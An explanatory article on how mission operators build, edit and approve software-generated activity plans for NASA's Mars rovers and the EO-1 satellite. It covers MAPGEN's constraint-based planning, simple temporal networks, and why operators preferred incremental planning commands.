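# How mission operators edit and approve machine-generated activity plans for Mars rovers and the EO-1 satellite

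## What does planning a spacecraft's day involve?

Spacecraft that explore Mars or photograph the Earth from orbit follow plans that operators on the ground prepare in advance. The operators decide what the spacecraft will do, check that it can do so safely, and approve the plan before they send it. An activity is one piece of work, such as a drive or a set of images, that has a duration and requires energy and other resources. An activity plan is the set of activities for a period, often a single day, with the times at which they run or may run.

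Operators traditionally built activity plans by hand and used software mainly to check them. Since the early 2000s, several NASA missions have used planning programs for part of the work. These programs schedule activities and sometimes select which ones to leave out. On a few spacecraft, the program has continued to change the plan in flight. Engineers who built or ran these programs wrote most of the published accounts. The fullest accounts cover the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, whose operators aimed to write a new plan every Martian day.

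### Why nobody steers a rover live

The Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. Each had six wheels, solar panels, a mast with cameras and an arm with instruments for studying rock up close. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, ran both. NASA planned for each rover to work for 90 sols. A sol is a Martian day, which lasts 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds. Spirit lasted six Earth years and Opportunity lasted 14.

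Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009), in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, rule out joystick control because a radio signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to get to Mars and back. Even with the planets at their closest, an operator would learn three minutes late that a wheel had started to dig into sand, and an order to stop would take three more minutes to arrive. Operators also lack a continuous link to the rover. They can send commands directly only while the Earth is above the rover's horizon, and most of the data comes back through satellites orbiting Mars, which pass over the rover a few times a sol.

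A rover has to work through a sol on instructions it already holds. Its computer can steer around some obstacles, and operators can write a drive as a series of short steps with safety checks between them. But operators on Earth have already decided what the rover will do that sol and in what order.

### One command cycle

The cycle began when a rover's results reached Earth in the Martian afternoon. The rover then shut down, and people on Earth worked through the Martian night. Engineers checked the state of the vehicle, and scientists studied the new images and measurements. Little of this could happen earlier, because the next sol's work depended on the results of the last one. If a drive had stopped short of a rock, for example, the arm could not study that rock in the morning.

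The scientists then said what they wanted. In *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, Parke and Mishkin (2005) charted a typical day from Spirit's first months, which included a two-hour meeting where about 66 people argued over rival proposals for the next sol. At this point nobody knew exactly how much the rover could do. As Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, the mission therefore encouraged scientists to ask for more than would fit, so that the final plan would use all the available energy and time. As a result, somebody had to leave out some observations in the next step.

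An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner combined the scientists' requests with the engineers' own (a test of a motor's heater, for instance) into a detailed plan for the sol. The operator's main tool was MAPGEN, a planning program from NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL. Scientists and engineers then went through the plan at an approval meeting, where they could still ask for changes.

Before a rover can carry out an approved activity plan, each activity, such as photographing an outcrop, has to be turned into a command sequence, a list of low-level instructions for the onboard computer. By 2009, according to Barrett and colleagues, the team used a script to turn the plan into a master sequence that started the other sequences in order. Instrument teams, often at their home institutions, supplied the observation sequences and could frequently pick one from an archive of every observation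 sequence that had run on Mars. Drives and arm movements needed new sequences each time because the hazards changed whenever the rover moved.

Some commands in the sequences had never been in the plan. MAPGEN did not model every housekeeping command, so operators added notes to its output in a spreadsheet, and the script turned those notes into commands too. The sequences the rover ran were therefore similar but not identical to the plan people had approved, and somebody still had to compare the two.

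In the last step, operators combined all the sequences and ran them through a simulation to check for timing errors and broken safety rules. After repairs and a final approval, they transmitted the sequences to the rover, which began carrying them out in the Martian morning.

In the nominal mission, the team had 19.5 hours to do all of this and used most of them. *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass, Wales and Shah, 2004) gives the planned length of the process as 19 hours, with one ten-hour shift to analyse incoming data and two to prepare commands. Parke and Mishkin say it took about 18 hours in early practice. Because a sol is about 39 minutes longer than an Earth day, staff who followed the rovers' clock came to work that much later each day. About 250 people worked this schedule, and the mission's managers knew from the start that the staff could not keep it up indefinitely.

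Bass and colleagues report that the process became much faster, averaging 8 hours by the beginning of the extended mission, and credit automation, training and experience. The team later went back to weekday shifts on Earth time, planning one to three sols per shift. This limited a rover to driving and moving its arm once per shift, no matter how many sols the shift covered, because operators had to see the result of one movement before planning the next. On the remaining sols, the rover stayed put and used its other instruments.

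### What limits a sol

Energy and data storage were the tightest limits. Spaceflight Now's *The Mars Exploration Rover spacecraft* puts the output of the solar panels at nearly 900 watt-hours per sol after landing, falling to about 600 by the end of the 90 sols as dust settled and the season changed. A one-kilowatt electric heater would use the larger amount in 54 minutes. This energy had to power the rover's motors, instruments, radio and computer, which drew so much that operators rationed the hours it was on. If an observation was the only activity that needed the computer at that hour, its energy budget therefore had to cover the computer as well as the camera.

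Heating also uses energy, because Mars is cold enough that motors and some instruments need warming before use and the batteries need warming at night. Warming takes time too, and how much depends on the temperature, which operators can only predict. An activity can't start on schedule if they allow too little time, and the rover sits idle if they allow too much. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to overestimate and add a margin. The margin protects the plan but leaves energy and time unused on most sols.

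The rover also had to send its data to Earth. In a pre-launch press kit, JPL gave the rate of the link through an orbiter as 128,000 bits per second, for several minutes once or twice a sol with each of two orbiters. A ten-minute pass at that rate carries about 77 million bits, or a little under 10 megabytes. The direct link to Earth ran at more than 11,000 bits per second and used far more of the rover's energy to send the same data. Unsent data stayed in the rover's memory and took up room needed for the next sol's images. Operators could not know beforehand how much data a pass would carry, because the amount varied with the orbiter's path across the sky and the direction in which the rover was parked.

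Orbital mechanics sets the times of communication passes, so the rest of the sol's plan also has to fit around them. The operators of the orbiters or of the Deep Space Network (NASA's worldwide set of large radio dishes) could shorten or cancel a pass at short notice. Any pictures that operators needed for the next plan had to be taken before the afternoon pass, or they would arrive too late.

The job is hard mostly because these limits interact. A long panorama uses energy, keeps the computer on, may need a heater to run first, and fills memory until the next pass. An operator who deletes it gets back some of each resource, and then has to work out which waiting requests can use that combination.

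### Flight rules

Besides staying within the limits, a plan must follow the flight rules, which specify how operators may safely use the spacecraft and its instruments. A rule for Spirit and Opportunity, for example, might forbid moving the arm while the rover is driving. Such a rule keeps the two activities from overlapping but doesn't set their order, so whoever builds the plan has to decide which goes first.

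*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports about 800 such rules for Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in February 2021. Around the time of landing, software checked about 60 of them automatically, and people checked most of the others by hand.

Operators can formally waive a flight rule after analysis, either because it does not apply in the circumstances or because the spacecraft is already in trouble and breaking the rule is the smaller risk. Barrett and colleagues complain that planning researchers tend to treat every flight rule as unbreakable and every violation as a flaw for the program to repair. A tool built on that assumption can hinder operators when they most need to depart from routine.

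### Checking a plan, making one, changing one in flight

The problem also arises in Earth orbit. NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite, launched on 21 November 2000, circled the Earth about every 90 minutes at a height of 705 kilometres and took detailed images of the ground. Its operators could predict its orbit roughly a week ahead, so they knew which targets would come into view and when.

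Software can help with plans like these in three ways, the most limited of which is checking them. APGEN, a plan editor that JPL had used on several missions before it became the front end of MAPGEN, works this way. An operator gives each activity a definite time, and the program simulates the whole plan. It calculates what happens to the battery, for example, and marks the places where the plan breaks a rule. The operator then has to repair the plan without the program's help. *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, describes the same division of labour in EO-1's original scheduling system. The system identified conflicts between activities, and a human planner resolved them one by one. Each fix could create a new conflict elsewhere, which the next check would show.

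Planning software on the ground does some of the repair itself. It takes the requests and the rules, looks for times that satisfy them all, and can add supporting activities that nobody requested, such as heating. MAPGEN worked this way. CASPER, the planner that JPL brought to EO-1, started from a plan with conflicts and made one change at a time until none remained. Both programs produced proposals that operators could review, rearrange or discard, and no plan was carried out in space until they approved it.

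An onboard planner runs on the spacecraft and can change the plan after approval. CASPER could also run onboard, so the same program could plan on the ground or in orbit. If software aboard EO-1 found fresh lava in an image of a volcano, CASPER could make room for another image of the site without waiting for anyone on Earth. On Perseverance, an onboard planner mostly saves time. If the rover finishes a drive early, it can start the next activity immediately instead of idling until a start time operators set the day before.

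Moving the planner onboard the spacecraft is the biggest change for the people who approve plans. Operators who approve a ground planner's output have seen the timetable, even if a program drew it up. An onboard planner produces the final timetable later, so operators instead approve a set of activities and the limits within which the software may arrange them.

Missions have been slow to accept autonomous software onboard, and Moffi and colleagues observe that it is rarer in flight than on the ground. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, a 2007 proposal to run CASPER aboard Spirit and Opportunity was not approved. The designers of the next rover, Curiosity, considered an onboard scheduler but left it out. The following sequence draws on Hazelrig and colleagues' history of the Mars tools and Rabideau and colleagues' report on EO-1.

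| Mission | Start | Main planning tools | Where software could change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1, Earth satellite | Launched November 2000 | MOPSS, which flagged conflicts; later CASPER | On the ground and in orbit |
| Spirit and Opportunity, Mars rovers | Landed January 2004 | MAPGEN | On the ground |
| Phoenix, Mars lander | 2008 | Phoenix Science Interface, with a scheduler from APGEN | On the ground |
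| Curiosity, Mars rover | 2012 | MSLICE | On the ground |
| Perseverance, Mars rover | Landed February 2021 | COCPIT (planning interface) and Copilot (ground scheduler); onboard planner from 5 October 2023 | On the ground; also on the rover since October 2023 |

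## How does a constraint-based plan represent the day?

Spirit and Opportunity's operators built each sol's plan with MAPGEN, which combined two programs that each stored the plan. The older program, APGEN, stored it as a timetable, while the newer one, EUROPA, stored the conditions that a timetable would have to meet. Most of what MAPGEN added to APGEN depended on those conditions, as did some of the trouble that operators later had with MAPGEN.

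### A timetable and a set of conditions

Engineers configured APGEN for a mission by writing an "adaptation" that defined the types of activity, their effects on the spacecraft and the combinations of effects that broke a rule. APGEN could then simulate and check a plan, but its database could not store a relation between two activities. If a scientist wanted one measurement half an hour after another, an operator could schedule them at 10:00 and 10:30, but the plan would not record the reason, so moving the first would not move the second.

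*MAPGEN Planner* (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With passive checking, an operator can schedule the picture for any time and only afterwards finds out if the time is wrong. MAPGEN enforced the limit during editing, so an operator who dragged the picture later could move it only as far as the end of the interval.

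EUROPA (the Extendable Uniform Remote Operations Planning Architecture), from NASA's Ames Research Center, represents each activity as an interval with a start, an end and some parameters. Each of these is a variable, whose value may still be open, and constraints limit the values that the variables can take together. Bresina and colleagues give the example of a panoramic camera heater that has to be on for 25 minutes from 8:00. EUROPA represents this as an interval with a start, an end, a state and a duration, which separate constraints set to 8:00, 8:25, "on" and 25 minutes. Because the constraints are separate, the two clock times can be removed without affecting the others. The heating then has no fixed place in the sol, but it still lasts 25 minutes, and any constraint that ties it to the camera still holds.

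MAPGEN kept both databases and passed changes in either one to the other. The developers kept APGEN partly because the mission required them to use it as the front end, and partly because EUROPA's constraints could not express everything that mattered. Jónsson, one of MAPGEN's developers, explains in the tutorial *Practical Planning Part I* that calculating power and heat took five minutes and worked only on a plan with every time filled in. Operators therefore needed a definite timetable before they could find out whether a plan would drain the battery.

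### Rules for every sol, requests for one

Many of the constraints came from the mission's model of the rover, which developers wrote in advance. Its rules applied to every activity of a given type on every sol. Any drive, for instance, needs the onboard computer to be on. The model also defined how a requested activity breaks down into smaller ones and how their times relate to those of the whole. Where an activity depends on some other condition, EUROPA adds that condition to the plan as a further interval. A mast camera picture adds one interval in which the mast is in use and another in which the rover stands still. Removing the picture also removes the intervals that only it needed. According to Jónsson, real plans had up to 100 requests and up to 3,500 low-level activities, so operators had directly requested only a small part of what the plan contained.

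Scientists supplied what the mission called daily constraints, each of which applied to a single sol. They might want several measurements of atmospheric haziness at least 30 minutes apart, or two measurements within 10 minutes of each other. *MAPGEN*, a later paper by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, gives the example of a drive to a particular big rock that has to finish by 13:30 local time. Developers could not write daily constraints into the model because these constraints varied unpredictably from sol to sol.

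APGEN did not represent constraints between activities, so its interface gave operators no convenient way to enter them. The developers therefore built a separate program, the Constraint Editor, which read in a plan and let the user add, change or delete constraints before passing the result to MAPGEN. Jónsson traces this late addition to a cut in MAPGEN's planned scope in 2003, and he lists problems with its use among the results of a test that August, five months before the first landing.

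The planner also added constraints of its own because of limits on what the underlying mathematics can represent. Bresina and colleagues call these expedient constraints.

### Bounds on the time between events

EUROPA reasoned about time with a simple temporal network, a structure set out in *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991). Its variables are time points, such as the start of a drive or the end of a communication pass. Each constraint puts a lower and an upper bound on the difference between two time points. One time point is the clock's zero, so "not before 10:00" is also a bound on a difference. A duration is a bound on the difference between an activity's start and end. To put one activity before another, the planner requires the time from the end of the first to the start of the second to be at least zero.

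For example, two measurements, A and B, might each last 10 minutes. The scientists want B to start 30 to 90 minutes after A starts, and they want both to fall between 10:00 and 12:00. These constraints imply a latest start for A, although nobody has set one. B has to start by 11:50 to finish by noon, so A has to start at least 30 minutes before that, by 11:20. Similarly, A cannot start before 10:00, so B cannot start before 10:30. A may therefore start from 10:00 to 11:20, and B from 10:30 to 11:50.

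This is easy to do in your head with two measurements, but for thousands of activities, a program can treat the network as a road map in which each time point is a place. Each upper bound is a one-way road whose length is the bound in minutes, so "B starts at most 90 minutes after A" becomes a road of length 90 from A's start to B's start. A lower bound becomes a road in the opposite direction with a negative length. If B starts at least 30 minutes after A, then A starts at most −30 minutes after B, so a road of length −30 runs from B's start to A's.

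Upper bounds on the time between events add up along a chain of constraints. In an example from a tutorial by Hunsberger (2004), the second event comes at most 30 units of time after the first, and the third comes at most 40 after the second, so the third comes at most 70 after the first. When several chains connect the same two events, each gives a valid bound, and the chain with the smallest total gives the tightest.

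The program finds A's latest start by looking for the shortest route from the zero point, here 10:00, to A's start. One route uses A's own deadline, running 120 minutes forward to A's end and 10 back to its start, which makes 110. Another runs 120 minutes forward to B's end, 10 back to B's start and 30 back to A's start, which makes 80. No route is shorter, so A must start by 11:20. The earliest start is the length of the shortest route in the opposite direction, from A's start to the zero point, with the sign reversed. Planning researchers call updating bounds this way propagation, because a change to one constraint can spread through the network to activities several steps away.

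The same calculation also shows when no timetable can satisfy a set of constraints. Suppose a 90-minute activity cannot begin before 10:00 and has to finish before A starts. A then cannot start before 11:30, but it must start by 11:20. On the map, the roads for these two limits form a round trip of 80 minutes out and −90 back, a total of −10. The negative total means that 10:00 would have to come at least ten minutes before itself, which is impossible.

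Dechter and colleagues show that a simple temporal network has a solution exactly when its map contains no round trip of negative length. The constraints along a negative round trip contradict each other, and planning researchers call such a set of constraints a nogood. When the map has no such trip, the shortest distances from the zero point give a valid timetable, with every time point at its latest possible time. Putting every time point at its earliest possible time also works. In the example, the latest timetable starts A at 11:20 and B at 11:50, and the earliest starts A at 10:00 and B at 10:30.

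A negative round trip also means there is no shortest route, because each extra lap makes the route shorter. EUROPA could not propagate bounds through a plan that broke a constraint, so MAPGEN always kept its underlying plan consistent.

These calculations are quick enough to use while someone is editing a plan, because an activity's earliest and latest times require only the shortest routes to and from the zero point. Bresina and colleagues cite the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes from a single point even when some distances are negative. Finding the shortest route between every pair of time points takes longer, and the time needed grows with the cube of the number of points. A plan with 3,500 activities has about 7,000 starts and ends, so a full table would hold about 49 million distances.

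### One plan, many timetables

Dechter and colleagues prove that in a simple temporal network, every time between an activity's earliest and latest start belongs to at least one complete timetable that satisfies all the constraints. An operator can therefore choose any time in that range and still fit in the other activities. If the operator puts A at 10:47, for example, B can go anywhere from 11:17 to 11:50.

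The guarantee covers only one choice at a time. A can start at 11:20 and B can start at 10:30, but not in the same timetable, because B would then start before A. The program therefore has to recalculate the bounds after each choice. For example, if it sets A to start at 10:00, B's latest start moves from 11:50 to 11:30, because B may start no more than 90 minutes after A. If the program recalculates every time, it can fix the time points in any order without having to change one later.

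The program could have no time left for a new time point only if one point it had already placed forced the new point to be later than another placed point allowed. The two placed points would then be farther apart than the route between them through the new point permits. This cannot happen, because the program took every route into account when it placed those two, including routes through points it had not yet placed.

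A flexible plan fixes the relations between activities but leaves their exact times open within such bounds, so it represents every timetable that satisfies the constraints. Hunsberger and Posenato (2021), in *Simple Temporal Networks*, consider this an advantage over earlier methods because a system can wait to set the times until it carries out the activities. MAPGEN used this flexibility only on the ground, while operators were still working on the plan.

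APGEN could show and simulate only definite times, so MAPGEN had to pick one of the many timetables that satisfied the constraints. At first it used the one that starts everything as early as possible, since that timetable is always valid. Jónsson recounts that users found this unintuitive, because a small change could shift a large part of the plan. When an operator removed one picture, for example, the remaining activities all moved earlier to close the gap. The developers then changed MAPGEN to keep each activity at its existing time if the constraints still allowed it, and otherwise to move it to the nearest time they did allow. According to Jónsson, users were solidly in favour of the change.

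His worked example has three activities in a row, at 10:00, 11:30 and 13:00, each with a three-hour range of possible starts. An operator adds a fourth activity at 11:00, between the first two, and the deadline for finishing everything moves from 16:00 to 15:00. Propagation reduces every range to one hour. The activity at 11:30 can now start only between 12:00 and 13:00, so MAPGEN moves it to 12:00 and leaves the others where they are. A start time on the screen could therefore be one that the constraints required or just the activity's previous start time.

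### An order nobody asked for

Some flight rules do not fit into a simple temporal network, because the network allows only one unbroken range for the difference between two time points. For example, if the arm may not move during a measurement, the movement has to end before the measurement starts or start after the measurement ends. The network can represent either alternative as an ordinary bound, but it cannot represent the choice between them.

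Dechter and colleagues also study networks that allow several separate ranges between two time points, for which the fast methods above are not enough. Deciding whether such a network has any solution is NP-hard, even with at most two ranges for each pair of time points. In the worst case, the time that every known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Two activities that must not overlap can go in either order, so twenty such pairs give more than a million combinations of orders.

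To keep two incompatible activities apart, MAPGEN's planner chose which would go first and added that order to the network as another bound. An ordering chosen this way is called an expedient constraint. Bresina and colleagues describe the choice as arbitrary.

The example can be extended with an arm movement, C, that lasts 40 minutes, also has to fall between 10:00 and 12:00, and may not overlap A. If the planner puts C before A, C cannot end before 10:40, so A cannot start before then. B has to wait at least another 30 minutes, so it cannot start before 11:10. If the planner puts C after A, the bounds are quite different.

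| Activity | Possible starts without C | Possible starts with C before A | Possible starts with C after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 to 11:20 | 10:40 to 11:20 | 10:00 to 11:10 |
| B | 10:30 to 11:50 | 11:10 to 11:50 | 10:30 to 11:50 |
| C | (not in the plan) | 10:00 to 10:40 | 10:10 to 11:20 |

Suppose the planner has put C first and an operator now wants A at 10:15. The scientists' constraints allow this, and so does the flight rule, as long as the arm moves afterwards. But the network now contains a bound that makes C end before A starts, and propagation enforces this bound just as it enforces the noon deadline. MAPGEN would give 10:40 as A's earliest start, although no scientist, engineer or flight rule required C to come first. B has also lost 40 minutes of its range, although no rule connects B with the arm.

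Every start time in A's range is still guaranteed to belong to some valid timetable. This guarantee covers less than an operator might assume, because a time outside the range may be ruled out by something a person requires or only by an order that the planner picked. The two orders together would let A start at any time from 10:00 to 11:20, but the network holds only one order at a time.

Jónsson's tutorial gives a less abstract example. The requests are for an early drive, one panoramic picture before it, and two more pictures and a thermal spectrometer reading after it. The camera and the spectrometer both use the mast, so they cannot work at the same time. The planner inserts the requests in order of priority, and the last is one of the later pictures. It puts this picture after the spectrometer reading rather than before it, although the requests give no reason to prefer either order.

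Bresina and colleagues explain that the planner tended to choose the order that kept activities closest to their existing times. If an operator had roughly sketched C at 10:00 and A at 10:30, the two would overlap by ten minutes. Putting C first would move A by only ten minutes, while leaving A in place and putting C after it would move C by 40. Because of this sketch, the planner would tend to put C first, even if the operator had never considered which should come first.

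When an order led to a contradiction, the planner could undo it and try another. The 90-minute activity from the earlier example cannot go before A, but it can go after A if A starts by 10:20. Searching all such combinations could take far too long, and operators had only about two hours for planning, so the developers limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority. If the planner reached that limit without finding a place for the activity, it left the activity out, even though there might have been room for it.

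Many expedient constraints also applied to activities that operators had not placed themselves. Two observations might be compatible overall, but if a low-level step in one could not overlap with a step in the other, the planner had to order those steps. Operators could be expected to know the scientists' constraints and how long each activity took, but Bresina and colleagues describe the planner's own ordering decisions as "hidden".

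## How did Mars Exploration Rover operators edit and approve plans?

The Tactical Activity Planner had about two hours to turn the scientists' and engineers' requests into a plan for the sol, and then had to explain the plan to them at the approval meeting. MAPGEN could build nearly the whole plan with a single command. Operators rarely used that command, mainly because they found it hard to explain a plan they hadn't helped build.

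### The operator who answered for the plan

Scientists chose the sol's observations before the operator started work in MAPGEN. They grouped individual pictures and measurements into named observations and gave each observation a priority. *Requesting Distant Robotic Action* (Wales, Shalin and Bass, 2007) describes how the names developed. The three researchers took notes and recorded video at the mission's meetings and rehearsals, but they also helped design the naming system they were studying, and Bass became deputy chief of the science team.

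During a rehearsal in 2001, scientists used a single name for both a target and whatever the rover did to it, which caused confusion when the rover did two things to the same rock. By the time of the landings, a name gave the instrument first, then usually the method and any special conditions. "Pancam_Tau_Anytime" meant that the panoramic camera should photograph the sun through filters, to measure dust in the air, at any time of day. "Post-MB_MI_5position_ElCapitan" meant five microscope pictures of a rock called El Capitan, taken after another instrument on the arm had finished with it. Engineers would have preferred numbers, but MAPGEN displayed the names along its timeline, coloured by priority, so an operator could often tell from the screen what the scientists wanted and when.

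The names could not express every constraint, though. According to NASA, scientists often had more than 100 constraints on a sol's activities, too many to remember. They recorded these in the Constraint Editor, and the operator had to produce a plan that met them all.

Planners learned the job mostly by watching others do it. Matt Lenda (2011), in *A Week In the Life, bSols 2694-2696*, recalls shadowing experienced planners on Opportunity for three months before the mission certified him. There was a checklist but no full procedure, which he thought would fill an impossibly long book. By then the planner also assembled the command sequences. The planner ran the projectors at the morning science meeting, where engineers told scientists which ideas would not work on Mars, and so had usually heard the arguments for an observation before deciding where to put it in the plan.

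Bresina and colleagues call the approval meeting the critical gate for an activity plan, because the operator had to understand the plan well enough to defend it against criticism and vouch that it was valid. Barrett and colleagues write that by 2009 the meeting also covered the results of the automatic checks and a simulation of the rover's movements. The team then held two more reviews, one for the finished sequences and one for the combined set that would go to the rover.

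### From the hopper into the plan

MAPGEN kept requests that were not in the plan in a holding area called the hopper. An operator could also move an activity from the plan back to the hopper, for instance to free some energy, and try it again later. Three commands moved requests from the hopper into the plan, and they differed in how much they let MAPGEN decide.

With "plan all", the operator left everything to MAPGEN, which tried to fit in as much science as it could within its limits on search effort.

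With "plan selected goals", the operator picked a few observations from the hopper, and MAPGEN scheduled them in the existing plan so that every constraint still held.

"Place selected goals" let the operator choose an individual activity and an approximate time for it. MAPGEN then searched for a plan that put the activity as close to that time as possible, so an activity requested for 10:00 might be scheduled for 10:15 if 10:00 wasn't possible.

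Suppose the plan in the example already has measurement A at 10:40 and measurement B at 11:10, while the 40-minute arm movement, C, is in the hopper. If an operator uses "plan selected goals" on C, MAPGEN chooses whether the arm moves before or after A. With "place selected goals", the operator can request 10:00, and C fits exactly into the 40 minutes before A. In both cases MAPGEN also adds an expedient constraint to fix the order, which keeps C before A when C is placed at 10:00.

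MAPGEN searched without pausing for operator input. Bresina and colleagues intended it to enforce constraints continuously in the background, but to build parts of the plan only when an operator told it to.

### Dragging an activity

An operator could move an activity already in the plan by dragging it along the timeline. In the ordinary kind of move, called a constrained move, MAPGEN kept the activity between the earliest and latest times that the constraints allowed. When the operator let go, MAPGEN moved any other activities that had to change as a result.

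If the operator moves the start of C from 10:00 to 10:20, perhaps to give the arm's motors longer to warm up, C ends at 11:00. The plan keeps C before A, so A moves from 10:40 to 11:00. B has to start at least 30 minutes after A, so it moves from 11:10 to 11:30. Bresina and colleagues describe this as "pushing" the other activities ahead of the one that moves. The operator could move the start of C no later than 10:40, because A would then start at 11:20 and B at 11:50, and B would finish at the noon deadline.

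A constrained move could not take C past A, even though the flight rule allows the two in either order. MAPGEN's super-move made this possible by suspending the planner's own orderings until the operator had finished dragging. An operator could use it to move C from 10:00 to 11:00, after A.

| Activity | Start in the original plan | After a constrained move of C to 10:20 | After a super-move of C to 11:00 |
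|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 minutes) | 10:40 | 11:00 | 10:40 |
| B (10 minutes) | 11:10 | 11:30 | 11:10 |
| C (40 minutes) | 10:00 | 10:20 | 11:00 |

After the super-move, A comes before C, so the operator can put A at 10:15, which was impossible while C came first. B can stay at 11:10 because that is 55 minutes after A, and the scientists asked for a gap of 30 to 90 minutes. The scientists' constraints still applied during a super-move, so it could not have put B 20 minutes after A.

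To use a super-move well, an operator had to suspect that the planner's choice of order was the obstacle. But a constrained move stopped in the same way whether the obstacle was that order, a deadline or a scientist's request.

### Keeping the plan familiar

To keep activities near their existing times, MAPGEN used a reference schedule that listed a preferred time for each one. In the example, moving C to 10:20 would also have allowed A at 11:10 and B at 11:45, but MAPGEN moved A only to 11:00 because that stayed closest to the preferred times.

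The preferred times could conflict with one another. An operator could roughly arrange several requests while they were still in the hopper, even if some overlapped, and then ask MAPGEN to complete the plan. The program kept to this arrangement where it could and resolved the overlaps.

MAPGEN updated the reference schedule as the plan changed, so an operator's deliberate edit survived later edits unless it conflicted with a constraint. Dragging an activity back therefore did not necessarily undo the effects of the first drag. If the operator returned C from 10:20 to 10:00, A and B could stay at 11:00 and 11:30, because these had become their preferred times and the constraints still allowed them.

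Bresina and colleagues thought the key to making the automation feel natural was to change the existing plan as little as possible. This also helped with the approval meeting. If adding one observation moved three other activities by a few minutes, the operator had only those changes to understand, instead of having to study a completely rearranged sol from the beginning.

### Why operators seldom used "plan all"

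Bresina and colleagues report that operators rarely used "plan all", although its plans contained a near-optimal number of observations. Planning researchers often judge a planner by how many requests it can fit in.

The plans tended not to have an intuitive structure, so operators had difficulty explaining them at the approval meeting. For example, if a scientist asked why a picture came after a spectrometer reading, and the planner had picked that order arbitrarily, the operator could only answer that the order broke no rules. The operator might have to trace the low-level activities involved to know even that.

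The plans also fell short on qualities that neither the model nor the priorities represented. When some observations had to be dropped, scientists often cared which combination they lost, which is hard to express by giving each observation its own priority. Engineers looked at how the plan used energy over the whole sol and how difficult it would be to turn into command sequences. Whether to exceed a limit could also be a matter of judgement, which counting observations could not settle. Lenda describes three sols in August 2011 when the team collected more than twice the recommended amount of data, knowing that the rover's memory would take days to clear.

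Operators mostly used "plan selected goals" instead, adding a few observations at a time. They could review and adjust each addition before making the next, and they had a complete plan ready at almost any point. This mattered because the deadline was strict. Wales and colleagues note that a team that missed its slot on the Deep Space Network lost a day of science.

Bresina and colleagues say that repeated use of "plan selected goals" led to a result similar to that of "plan all". If the plans really were alike, their structure cannot be the only reason operators found the one built with "plan selected goals" easier to explain. A more likely reason is that they had watched it being built. An operator who had added the drive, then a panorama, then a spectrometer reading would know what each addition had displaced and could tell the meeting. However, the paper does not define "similar". The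 two plans may have held about the same number of observations but arranged them quite differently.

All of this comes from people who worked on MAPGEN. Bresina and colleagues draw on what they saw during development and operations, and on early user tests in which operators found a fully automatic plan too difficult to analyse in the time they had. They don't report how many operators took part in those tests or how often anyone used each command. They also did not run an experiment comparing operators who used "plan all" with operators who worked in small steps.

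The claim that operators avoided the command is still quite believable. The developers watched the mission's operators at work and had little reason to invent a story in which the most automated part of their own program was ignored. Their explanation of why operators avoided it is less certain, because operators might also have done so if they didn't trust the program or had learned to plan in small steps from the person they shadowed.

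### How the work changed with practice

Barrett and colleagues, writing from JPL, where the operators worked, reported that activity planning for a single sol took up to four hours at first. By 2009, five years after the landings, planning as many as three sols often took less than 45 minutes.

They credit much of this to an Excel spreadsheet. The day before a planning shift, the team used it to prepare a "skeleton plan" for each sol. The spreadsheet held the communication passes, the direction the rover was expected to face and its predicted solar energy. The team then adjusted the lengths of a few large blocks, such as "Remote Sensing" and "AM Science", until the sol's energy balance looked acceptable. This often took less than 15 minutes per sol. Scientists chose observations to fill the blocks, and if something important did not fit, they could ask for a longer block or a new one.

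People had therefore settled the outline of the sol before the observations reached MAPGEN. Most of the constraints simply put the science activities one after another inside their blocks, and a largely automatic process added them. MAPGEN added heating and worked out when the computer had to be on. The operator then compared the result with the energy limits, deleted or shortened observations if necessary, and moved others earlier to close the gaps. Barrett and colleagues say that on most days this amounted to "a simple plan inspection process".

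The constraints made it easy to slide one activity, because MAPGEN kept the rest in order, but they made large changes harder. In a three-sol plan, for example, moving an observation from one sol to another violated the constraints that tied it to its block and its neighbours. Operators could do it, but it was difficult and they had little time, so people rarely thought it worth asking.

Early in the day, the team only needed to know when the rover would be awake and how much energy it would use. Barrett and colleagues report that the team used the spreadsheet because opening the full planner to answer those questions took too much time. The spreadsheet also fits well with the idea that operators preferred a plan whose structure they had set themselves, but Barrett and colleagues do not discuss "plan all".

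Even with a good outline, the plans for some sols needed repeated changes. *My first day roving on Mars* (2013), a blog post by a trainee planner on Opportunity, describes a shift that was supposed to be easy. The rover had to drive a couple of metres to a rock and take some pictures. But two long observations on the previous sol had left the battery at 80 per cent, and the team soon found that the drive would drain it to a dangerous level. They gave the rover a morning nap so that it could charge in the sun, but the plan needed several more rounds of changes before it cleared the limit, by 0.1 amp-hour.

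The same drive would have taken the rover over a small rock that might have hit its arm, which hangs slightly low when stowed. The rover drivers rotated a 3D simulation on screen for everyone to see. A scientist on the phone suggested raising the arm, but the lead planner refused because the arm might bob about. They decided to stop at the rock and photograph it. Software could check the energy problem against a numerical limit, but people had to debate how much risk to take with the arm. At the final walk-through, staff around the room called out "check!" as each confirmed that their part of the plan was right.

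Approval could be quick if people had prepared. One day in August 2011, Opportunity's drivers faced an unusually awkward set of arm movements and asked to delay the approval meeting until 1 pm. Lenda had learned to expect a long day whenever the meeting was that late. This time the meeting lasted 15 minutes, the next review took 20, and the team finished earlier than on the day before. He attributes this to the planned delay, which gave everyone time to prepare and made them take the difficulty seriously. This is one planner's impression of one day, but it suggests that much of the work of getting a plan approved happened before the approval meeting.

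### Did MAPGEN produce more science?

The only published figure for MAPGEN's benefit comes from its own promoters. Kanna Rajan, who led the MAPGEN project, and his team reported in a 2004 NASA announcement, carried by SpaceNews, that mission personnel estimated MAPGEN had increased science by between 20 and 40 per cent.

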